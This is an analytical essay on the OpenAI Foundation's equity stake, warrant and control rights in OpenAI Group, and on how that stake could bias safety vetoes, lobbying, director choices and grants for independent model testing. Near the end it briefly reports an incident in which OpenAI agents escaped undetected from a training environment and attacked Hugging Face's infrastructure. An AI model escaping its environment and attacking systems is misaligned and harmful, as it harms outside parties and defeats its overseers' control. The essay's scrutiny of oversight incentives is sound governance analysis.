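# Foundations funded by equity in the AI company they are meant to hold accountable

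## How did a charity come to depend on the company it oversees?

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. It appoints the company's directors, and a committee of its board can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. It is also one of the company's largest shareholders. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, and those shares, together with a right to receive more, make up nearly all of its wealth. So if the Foundation makes a decision that lowers the company's value, its own wealth falls too.

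### Charities and their supervisors

A charity holds its assets for a public purpose. It may pay salaries, but it has no shareholders and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Many charities pay for their work with the income and gains from an endowment, which is a pool of assets. An endowment can include equity, meaning shares that entitle their holder to part of a company's value.

A charity's directors owe it fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own, and the duty of care requires them to make informed, careful decisions. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the Foundation's directors owe these duties to the organisation, to its mission and to the public it exists to benefit.

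Shareholders can sue directors who fail them, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to do so. OpenAI is an extreme case because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI defines AGI as an AI system that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people do.) State law therefore makes the attorney general, an elected official, responsible for acting on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI is overseen by two attorneys general because its founders incorporated it in Delaware and based it in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's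 attorney general, Rob Bonta, has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state and protecting their assets.

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and other people affected by the company's conduct, as OpenAI's lawyers explained in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The attorneys general obtained one exception, under which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

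### A director's conflict and a charity's conflict

A conflict of interest arises when a person who must decide on behalf of others stands to gain or lose by the decision. The familiar kind involves an individual, such as a charity director who privately owns shares in a company whose conduct the charity is about to judge. The well-known remedies are for her to disclose the shares, sell them, or leave the room while her colleagues vote.

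When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the new company, and that only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict (OpenAI, 2019). Critics thought these rules were too narrow. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy at UCLA's law school, told the journalist Garrison Lovely in April 2025 that OpenAI had defined independence by whether a director owned equity, while the law also considers interests in a charity's suppliers and customers. Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, counted at least seven directors who had significant investments, personally or through a spouse, in companies that did business with OpenAI. One was the chair, Bret Taylor, whose startup Sierra is an OpenAI customer. Taylor has promised to stay out of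 decisions in which he has a conflict.

Even if no OpenAI director owned shares in the company or had a business that bought from it or sold to it, the Foundation would still own its stake. The conflict would belong to the institution, and an honest director would feel it as much as a dishonest one, perhaps more, because looking after the charity's assets is part of her job. She would know that holding back a profitable model could leave the charity with less money for medical research. Recusal would not help, because all the directors serve the same charity and nobody would be left to vote.

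In an institutional conflict of interest, unlike an individual one, directors don't stand to gain personally, so a director who votes to halt a release loses none of her own money. That should weaken the conflict's influence on her vote, though how much is an empirical question. Rules written for individual conflicts don't address the influence that remains.

### From laboratory to shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charitable research laboratory with no products or revenue. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, and technology companies gave it computing credits. The founders wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and at this stage they could, because the charity's income did not depend on any company's sales.

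Computing costs ended that arrangement. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than they could hope to raise in donations. They created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what its investors and employees could earn. In exchange for some of its assets, the nonprofit received a capped stake, priced using an independent valuation, and the residual, meaning all the profit left over once everyone had reached their caps.

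The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the money they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and any return beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor, expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and did not publish the details of the caps then in force. It may also have loosened them. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. If the increases compound, a cap would double in about four years, and the nonprofit would have to wait longer for its share.

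In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Investors reportedly began to demand a more ordinary structure. OpenAI (2024) proposed one that December, arguing that it needed to raise far more capital and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer control the company, but would receive shares in it, hire a staff and "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

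That plan would have removed the institutional conflict, in a way. A grantmaker with no say over the release of models can own any amount of OpenAI stock, because the stock cannot influence a decision the grantmaker never makes. But the plan would also have ended the charity's oversight, which was its opponents' main objection. Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless". Her UCLA colleague Michael Dorff told Lovely that he could not see any sum of money that would let the nonprofit pursue its mission better than control of the company did. A former OpenAI employee compared the nonprofit to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology that held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943 and was asked to name a price for it.

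In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, the board changed its plan. The nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder. The company would still remove the caps, and everyone would hold ordinary stock instead. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published with the decision, Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that the field had many strong companies.

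The opponents of the December plan recovered much of the control they had fought for, the investors got rid of the caps, and the charity took its compensation in OpenAI stock. Attorney General Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, but she also wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly in financial terms. Attorney General Bonta's agreement not to object rested in part on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The officials who sought to keep money out of safety decisions were also responsible for making sure the charity was compensated.

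The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft received roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors received 47%. In April 2025, Dorff had pointed out that the nonprofit's mission could be enforced only through a lawsuit Musk had brought over OpenAI's turn towards profit or through action by the attorneys general. In 2026 a federal judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, so for now enforcement falls to the attorneys general.

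### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Full, through the nonprofit's board | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors; can halt the release of models |
| Stake | About 2% (press report, 2023) | Roughly 9–19% (press reports, early 2025) | 26%, worth about $130 billion at closing |
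| Profits above the caps | All of them | None | None, since no caps remain |
| Other rights | None reported | None reported | A warrant, which brings more shares if the price rises enough |

The table follows a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy lawyers that had urged the attorneys general to step in. The statement's 2% figure for the old stake is weakly supported, because OpenAI never published the stake's size. The figure goes back to a November 2023 Reuters story, republished in Carrier Management (2023), that attributes it to the news site Semafor. The range for the December plan comes from dividing a rumoured $30 billion by two valuations of the company.

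Whether the charity gained from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes, and a simplified calculation gives a rough break-even point. Let C be the sum of all holders' caps, and suppose that all holders reach their caps together. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would collect about 2% of payouts until they totaled C, and everything after that. Under the new terms, it collects 26% of all payouts. Leaving aside the warrant and any later issue of shares, the two are equal when total payouts reach about 1.3 times C. Below that level the new terms pay the charity more, and for most of the range they pay about thirteen times as much. Above it the old terms pay more, and the gap grows as payouts increase.

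Writing in Obsolete on the day the deal closed, Lovely used an economist's assumptions about the worth of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the caps on investors' returns, the overwhelming majority of that sum would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas a 26% stake would come to about $8 trillion. Lovely fairly answers doubts about such an outcome by arguing that investors would hardly have fought to remove caps they never expected to reach. The nonprofit's claim was probably becoming more likely to pay out when the nonprofit gave it up.

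Some critics concluded that the charity had sold too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The critics may well be right about the price, but a larger payment in the same stock would have worsened the conflict of interest, since even more of the charity's wealth would have depended on OpenAI's share price.

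The exchange also changed the kind of wealth the charity had. Its right to profits above the caps was worth something only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable enterprises in history, and until then it could not fund grants. Bad news that cut the company's valuation by a fifth would have made little practical difference to the nonprofit. The Foundation now owns shares that have a price today. At closing, the value of its 26% stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so a fall of a fifth would have cost the Foundation $26 billion. With a 2% stake, it would have lost about $2 billion. By the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

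OpenAI regards this link as a merit. It explains in *Our structure* that the new structure ties the Foundation's resources directly to the long-term value the company creates. Taylor (2025) likewise wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake will be worth more the better the company does, and that the proceeds will pay for philanthropy. Both statements are true, but the stake will also lose value if the company does badly.

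The Foundation now has three jobs. It has to oversee OpenAI Group, which includes stopping a release when safety requires it. It has to preserve its assets, which are almost entirely OpenAI Group stock. And it has to give money away. It has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against the risks of AI, though its grants in 2025 came to only about $41 million. A rising share price helps the Foundation preserve its assets and fund its grants, but oversight may require the same directors to take actions that lower it.

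## What exactly does the OpenAI Foundation own?

The Foundation owns ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, a right to receive more of them later, and a special class of stock that lets it choose the company's directors. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 and reported on it in December 2026. The Foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It finished the year with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which gave it more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

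Fourteen million dollars would not have covered even the $41 million in grants the Foundation made in 2025, so it must have received more cash during the year. It approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same filing.

Dividends are unlikely to fund the Foundation's grants soon. The blogger Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. For now, the Foundation can use its shares to fund grants only by selling some or borrowing against them, and the amount it can raise either way depends on the share price.

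### The ordinary shares

The Foundation's ordinary shares do not yet trade on a public market. Until the company lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027, valuations come from funding rounds, in which new investors agree on a price.

OpenAI's valuation has risen quickly. In September 2025, Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. When the restructuring closed seven weeks later, the 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. The company's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Deutscher (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors paid in $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

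A 26% share of $1.25 trillion would be $325 billion, but the Foundation probably owns less than 26% by now. When a company sells new shares, existing holders who buy none are diluted, meaning they own a smaller fraction of the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If the $852 billion valuation includes that money, the new investors received about 14% of the company, and a holder who previously had 26% was left with about 22%. The November round would reduce that by less than half a percentage point, even if it raised the full $20 billion.

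| Date | Value of OpenAI Group | Foundation's share | Value of its ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| December 2025 | About $540 billion | 26%, if unchanged | $140.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $852 billion | About 22% (estimate) | About $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | About 22% (estimate) | About $275 billion |

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the attorneys general's conditions and put the stake at close to $200 billion, which fits the estimate for May. The true percentage could be lower if OpenAI has also issued shares to employees. OpenAI's page on its structure still gives only the figure at closing.

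The $1.25 trillion valuation is uncertain. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI extended the round when it had about $11 billion of the $20 billion. EconoTimes reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% equity stake, which could reduce the Foundation's share further. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. Issuing new shares would dilute all shareholders proportionally and reduce the Foundation's stake from about 22% to 21%. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, its stake would fall to about 17%, while other investors would keep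 their full stakes.

### Class N stock

The Foundation holds all of OpenAI Group's Class N stock, which gives it the power to appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells or merges material assets, amends its governance guidelines, issues more Class N shares, or creates other stock that votes on directors. Buying ordinary shares does not give an investor any of these powers.

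Ordinary shareholders have one way to push back, which is to dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain noted in 2025. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. It can vote its own ordinary shares against a dismissal, so its stake partly protects its control.

The power to halt a model's release comes from a separate contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this contract and the Class N powers will remain in force after a stock-market listing.

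Class N stock appears to bring in no money. Its published terms cover governance and don't mention dividends or a claim on the company's value. The tax figures are consistent with this, because the equity and the rights to further shares make up the whole $167 billion. Unless OpenAI included Class N stock in the equity figure, it assigned no value to the control, which Chan Loui had called "priceless".

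The Foundation's powers and its wealth come from separate legal instruments. It could in principle appoint OpenAI Group's board without owning any ordinary shares, in which case it would lose no money if the share price fell.

### How the warrant works

The Foundation's right to further shares takes the form of a warrant, whose terms OpenAI has described in outline. If the share price is above a set price when the warrant expires after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional stock, and the larger the difference, the more stock it gets. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant" extra equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold by then. It has not published the number of shares or the set price in dollars. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI does not define "significant".

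A simple model fits this description. Let K be the set price, P the share price at expiry, and N the number of shares underlying the warrant. If P is above K, a right to buy N shares at K is worth N × (P − K), because the holder could buy at K and sell at P. Many warrants let the holder take that gain in stock instead of paying cash for all N shares. Dividing the gain by the share price gives the number of shares:

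shares received = N × (P − K) / P when P is greater than K, and none otherwise.

An ordinary purchase would not match OpenAI's description. The Foundation would be entitled to buy all N shares even if the price had barely passed K, and it would need an enormous amount of cash to do so.

Suppose that the share price starts at $100 and the set price is $1,000. For every 100 underlying shares, the Foundation would receive:

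| Share price at expiry | Multiple of starting price | Shares received | Value of those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| $1,500 | 15 | 33.3 | $50,000 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 50 | $100,000 |

The warrant pays nothing if the share price is below ten times its starting level. As the price rises from 15 to 20 times that level, the warrant doubles in value, while an ordinary share gains a third.

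A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of only 16.6% a year. On the dilution estimates above, the price has slightly more than doubled since closing. The company's total value has risen two and a half times, but part of that is money from new investors, which doesn't raise the price of a share. Growth of about 12% a year from now until October 2040 would complete the tenfold rise. With the present number of shares, the company would then be worth roughly $6 trillion.

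### Is the $26.8 billion the warrant?

The $26.8 billion is very probably the value of the warrant, which is the only right to further shares that OpenAI has announced for the Foundation. OpenAI described the warrant as additional to the 26% stake, and the New York Times counted the $26.8 billion separately from that stake. IT之家 uses the Chinese word for warrants in its account of the $167 billion.

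OpenAI's accounts add weaker support. According to Zitron, they include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". Quartz (2026) reported that the Financial Times had verified the documents. OpenAI therefore had at least one warrant on its books at an estimated value in 2025. But a company can issue warrants to many parties, and neither report identifies the holder.

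If the $26.8 billion is the warrant, it gives a clue to the size of N. The Black–Scholes formula is the usual way to value such a right. Its inputs include the current share price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility (how widely the share price swings from year to year). The table assumes a set price of ten times the price at closing, an interest rate of 4% and no dividends.

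| Assumed yearly volatility | Warrant's value per underlying share, relative to an ordinary share | Implied N, as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 23% |
| 60% | 51% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 7% |

These estimates are rough, and whoever valued the warrant for OpenAI may have used another method, but they suggest a large holding. If N is 10% of the company and the share price reaches twenty times its starting level, the warrant will deliver stock worth about $500 billion.

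The warrant also matters long before it pays out, because its estimated value moves with the share price. Under each of the three assumptions, a small change in the price at the end of 2025 would have affected the Foundation's wealth as if it owned another 6% to 9% of the company, so the 26% alone understates its exposure.

### Why the warrant gains from volatility

The same warrant is worth more than three times as much per underlying share at 80% volatility as at 40%, because its holder collects the gains above the set price and bears none of the losses below it.

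If OpenAI's share price were certain to finish at exactly ten times its starting level, the warrant would pay nothing. If the price instead had an even chance of finishing at two times or eighteen times its starting level, the average would still be ten times, so an ordinary share would be worth the same on average. But the warrant would now have an even chance of paying eight times the starting price for each underlying share, so the added uncertainty alone would raise its average payout from zero to four times the starting price.

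The warrant can even make a bad gamble look attractive. If the company has an even chance of finishing at eighteen times its starting price or becoming worthless, the average falls from ten times the starting price to nine, and the ordinary shares lose a tenth of their expected value. The warrant still pays four times the starting price on average, because it would also pay nothing if the company finished at two times that price. For a foundation with 26% of the ordinary shares, the warrant's gain outweighs the loss on the shares if N is more than 6.5% of the company, and all three estimates of N are above that.

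An overseer that cared only about its average wealth would therefore accept an even chance of ruin. The Foundation has good reasons not to think this way, including that a charity with grants to pay every year should fear losing its whole endowment. The example also makes the gamble look better by placing the company at the set price, where uncertainty helps the warrant most. If the choice were between a certain fivefold rise and an even chance of a ninefold rise or total loss, the warrant would pay nothing in any case, and the Foundation would lose on average by gambling.

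### Does the warrant reward speed?

Not For Private Gain raised a different objection in November 2025. It argued that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better, which could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions on releasing models. The objection assumes that the Foundation earns its extra shares if the share price rises tenfold at any time within 15 years.

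OpenAI's wording suggests a different contract, since it refers to a tenfold increase "after 15 years" and ties the number of shares to the price "at expiration". Taylor was less precise on the day the deal closed. He wrote of additional ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone", which critics could easily take to mean a target that counts whenever the company hits it. The fuller description is probably the better guide, but only the contract can settle the matter. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to disclose the warrant's economics.

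Three possible histories show what depends on the answer:

| Path of the share price | Price counts only at expiry in 2040 | Price counts at any time before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 12 times the starting price in 2031, then falls to 6 times by 2040 | Pays nothing | Pays |
| Stays below 10 times until 2038, then ends at 15 times | Pays | Pays |
| First passes 10 times in 2042 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

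If only the price in 2040 counts, a committee could hold back a model for six months in 2027 with little effect on the warrant's value, unless the delay left OpenAI permanently weaker than its competitors. A hasty release would reduce the warrant's value if it raised the price for a year but then led to an accident and a lasting loss of customers. On this reading, the warrant rewards durable growth, which a careful overseer might also want, but it also rewards volatility, which such an overseer should not want.

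If the price can meet the condition at any time, a short boom is enough. The Foundation could gain from a release that pushed the price above the threshold in 2031 even if the consequences ruined the company in 2033, especially if it sold the new shares in between. The warrant would also be much more likely to pay out. In a simple model where the logarithm of the price drifts neither up nor down, the chance of ever reaching a given level is twice the chance of finishing above it.

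The critics are right that the deadline creates some pressure for speed on either reading, because growth that arrives in 2042 earns the Foundation nothing from the warrant. How much pressure depends on the date and the share price. With almost 14 years left, a delay of a few months is unlikely to affect whether the warrant pays. But if the share price is just below the set price in 2039, the same delay could cost the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars, and by then the models it is judging will presumably be far more powerful.

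## How could the stake tilt a safety decision?

Suppose OpenAI has a model ready for release and its testers ask for three more months because they aren't sure the model is safe. Waiting would cost OpenAI revenue and let its rivals catch up, so investors would value the company a little less. The decision falls to the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. Assume its members have none of their own money at risk and want only to do good.

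### A model of the decision

Let H be the expected harm that the delay would avoid, which is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage the accident would do. Let B be the benefit the public would lose by waiting. An overseer without a stake delays the release when

H > B.

The Foundation has something else to consider, because its shares pay for its grants. Let L be the company value lost through the delay, s the Foundation's share of the company, and g the good done per dollar granted. The Foundation loses s × L dollars, which would have done g × s × L of good. If its directors count those future grants, they delay only when

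H > B + g × s × L.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's ordinary shares were worth about $140 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion. Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that the Foundation expected to put at least $1 billion into its programmes over the following year. A single delay could therefore cost more than a year of planned grants. If the shares are now worth about $275 billion, a 1% fall would cost $2.75 billion, and a 10% fall would cost more than the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. The warrant would add to these losses.

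An example with everything measured in lives shows how the extra term can change a decision. Suppose the delay would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 million people, so H is 50,000 lives. Waiting would postpone medical and other benefits worth 5,000 lives. Grants save one life for every $10,000, and the delay lowers the value of a $540 billion company by 1%. These numbers are invented, except for the company's value and the sizes of the stakes.

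| Overseer's share of the company | Its loss from the delay | Lives its grants would have saved | Harm needed to justify the delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 5,000 lives | Delay |
| 2% (reported for 2023) | $108 million | 10,800 | 15,800 lives | Delay |
| 26% (since October 2025) | $1.4 billion | About 140,000 | About 145,000 lives | Release |

The accident is equally likely and equally deadly in each row. The overseer with a 26% stake still releases the model, and with these numbers it would release it even if the delay cut the company's value by only a third of one percent. The result is sensitive to g, however. If saving a life takes more than about $31,000 in grants, that overseer delays too.

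The stake matters only when H falls between the two thresholds. Every overseer would halt an obviously dangerous model and release an obviously safe one. A committee is likely to argue about the doubtful cases in between.

The pressure in this example comes from a director's belief in the grants, not from greed. The more good she believes they do, the higher her g and the more reluctant she will be to delay, so the pressure may be strongest on the directors who care most about the charity's work. The mission-only rule bars OpenAI Group's directors from weighing stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but such a director might think her reasoning complies with it, since curing Alzheimer's disease, one of the Foundation's first research priorities, would plainly benefit humanity.

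The stake could also influence her without her doing the sum. H is an estimate of something that hasn't happened, and experts will disagree about it by large factors, while anyone can look up the share price of a listed company. A committee that would rather not delay can accept the lower of two respectable estimates of H, or settle for an extra safeguard where it might have demanded a halt. Each decision would look defensible from outside, which makes the bias hard to detect. Experiments on paid auditors provide some of the closest evidence on how strong this effect might be.

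### Should the lost grants count?

A defender of the Foundation could accept the whole model and argue that the second inequality is the right one, because losing grants does real harm. If a delay means that fewer patients get a treatment, the resulting deaths matter as much as deaths in an AI accident. On this view, the overseer without a stake makes a mistake by ignoring them.

This is a good reply, but the Foundation differs from a charity that spends nearly all its income each year and would have to close a clinic if its shares fell. After losing $1.4 billion, the Foundation would still have almost $139 billion in shares, and it could lose more than four-fifths of that and still cover its $25 billion commitment. It could therefore still make every grant it has announced after a 1% fall. The fall would cancel the last grants it ever makes, perhaps decades from now, so g should measure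 the good that those would do. If the Foundation funds its best opportunities first, its last grants will do less good than today's.

Part of L is also a transfer from OpenAI's owners to a competitor's, because customers who won't wait three months can buy from the competitor instead. On that part, the world loses the difference between the good the Foundation would have done with the money and the good the competitor's owners will do with it. The difference may be large, since most investors don't give their gains away, but it is smaller than g × s × L.

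The reply is more tempting when it appeals to the Foundation's AI safety grants, but it would then excuse almost any profitable release. In a particular case, releasing a slightly risky model today could fund the research that makes much more powerful models safe. But money doesn't seem to be what limits the Foundation's safety work at present. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The Foundation could give many times that sum without any rise in the share price.

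Even where the lost grants deserve full weight, they are lost only because the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock. If the Foundation held the same $140 billion in government bonds, the delay would cost it next to nothing and the two inequalities would give the same answer. So the reply can justify counting the loss while the Foundation owns the shares, but it doesn't justify keeping the shares.

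### Do profit and the mission advance together?

OpenAI argues that the company's success pays for the charity's work and that the two seldom conflict. When the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote that giving OpenAI Group the same mission as the Foundation ensures that mission and commercial success "advance together". He also said that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Getting resources sooner is an advantage over the old claim on profits above the caps.

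This is probably right for most of what the company does. If a hospital buys a model that diagnoses patients better, the patients gain, OpenAI earns revenue and the Foundation's shares rise. But decisions like that don't need a safety veto. The SSC has its power for cases where the company would profit from a release and the public might suffer, and knowing that their interests usually align doesn't help the committee decide those cases.

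In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's mission and strong returns are compatible, but that the mission comes first if they ever conflict. Asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the stock fell, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could.

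A public promise of this kind has some practical value. Investors who buy the stock expecting safety delays will be less alarmed when one comes, so the price should fall by less, which means a smaller L in the model. But investors who believe the promise should also pay less for the stock initially, and the Foundation would bear part of that cost immediately. The promise is also easy to make before the company has listed its shares. Altman was answering a question about missed profits, and a long halt to a flagship model would be a much harder test of the commitment.

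### An owner's fear of disaster

Some people would argue that the stake should make the Foundation more careful. An AI disaster could destroy OpenAI, and the Foundation, as one of its largest owners, would then lose most of its wealth, a loss that an overseer with no shares would not face.

The argument works well for failures that hurt customers and soon become public. If a model gives businesses bad financial advice, they cancel their contracts and the share price falls. The company may lose more than its customers did, in which case an owner has reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires.

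To put this fear into the model, let p be the reduction in the chance of a disaster that the delay would bring, and D the company value that the disaster would destroy. The Foundation's net loss from delaying is then s × (L − p × D), and it delays when

H > B + g × s × (L − p × D).

If p × D is larger than L, the stake favours delay. But D can't be larger than the value of the whole company. So if a delay costs 1% of that value, the stake can favour delay only if waiting lowers the chance of disaster by at least one percentage point, even when the disaster would wipe out the company. Below that, the stake favours release, however terrible the disaster would be.

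In the earlier example, the delay removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident. Even if that accident were certain to wipe out the company, removing the risk would be worth $540 million to OpenAI's owners, a tenth of the $5.4 billion the delay would cost them. The harm needed to justify waiting would fall from about 145,000 lives to about 131,000, and the overseer with a 26% stake would still release the model.

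The gap arises because most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Valuing each of the 50 million lives lost in the accident at only $1 million puts the harm at $50 trillion, more than ninety times what OpenAI was worth at the end of 2025. The company could not pay that, and under limited liability its shareholders would not have to make up the difference, so they could lose no more than the value of their shares. They would lose the same amount whether the accident killed 50 million people or 500 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because increasing a court judgment beyond what a company owns doesn't deter it any further.

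Many harms would cost the company less than it could afford to pay. Victims would have to prove that OpenAI's model had caused their injury, which is hard if a criminal used several models to plan an attack, or if the damage took years to appear. So D could be small even when H is enormous. The warrant weakens the deterrent further, because large swings in the share price make it more valuable.

OpenAI has already had one serious accident that harmed an outsider. In 2026 a swarm of its AI agents escaped undetected from a training environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure, notes that California's attorney general is investigating the incident. The attack became public in July, and OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between May and November. It might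 have risen further without the attack, and OpenAI had trouble filling the November funding round, so the comparison can't isolate the attack's effect. Still, the attack clearly didn't cause the kind of collapse in value that would make an owner fear another one.

### Lobbying and the choice of directors

The same model applies to decisions beyond individual releases. A law requiring outside audits of every powerful model could lower OpenAI's profits for years, so L might be far larger than for a three-month delay. The Foundation would share that loss while having a duty to judge whether the law served the public. Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule because it does not explicitly cover lobbying, so the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests when deciding which laws to support.

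After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in favour of strengthening the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, as *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges. The letter is evidence that a company with a valuable stock won't oppose every safety rule. But a rule that binds all developers hurts OpenAI less than a restraint it accepts alone, because its competitors have to slow down too. A better test of the Foundation's influence would be a proposal that helped the public and hurt OpenAI more than its rivals.

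The Foundation also chooses OpenAI Group's directors. If it wants its shares to rise, it has a reason to prefer people who are good at growing a company, and each director may affect hundreds of later decisions. In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. In September Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined only the Foundation's board. These appointments are consistent with such a preference but are weak evidence of it, because any company preparing to list its shares would want directors who understand finance.

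### Paying for research that could lower the share price

The Foundation's grants can reduce the value of its own stake. Suppose a research team asks for $5 million to test OpenAI's models, with a one-in-ten chance of exposing a flaw that would cut the company's value by 1%. The expected loss on a $140 billion stake is $140 million, or 28 times the grant. For the public, the chance of exposing the flaw is the best reason to fund the work. An early discovery might also save the company from a worse failure later, but the owners' interest in avoiding that failure is still capped.

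In November 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that this conflict might bias OpenAI against technical safety research that could identify risks in its own models, and towards job-training schemes that bring in business by teaching people to use ChatGPT.

The Foundation's grant process leaves room for such a bias. According to the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the officer will find and investigate promising work on independent testing and on methods of controlling AI systems, then make recommendations to the board. Nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of OpenAI Group, so most of the people who decide whether to fund a test of OpenAI's products owe duties to the company that sells them. The Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently", which is true of its legal form but hard to reconcile with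 that overlap.

The staff may well propose critical work, since the advertisement asks for someone with independent judgment about AI risks and Zaremba himself argues that model safety needs independent institutions to evaluate it. Even if the board approved all of it, the conflict could still affect the research, because a group that hopes for a second grant has a reason to choose a less awkward question. Some critics made a similar complaint about a $2 million programme on the harms of AI that OpenAI announced in late 2025. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), they called it "grantwashing", meaning that small grants could create conflicts of interest for researchers and prevent independent inquiry while the largest risks went unexamined.

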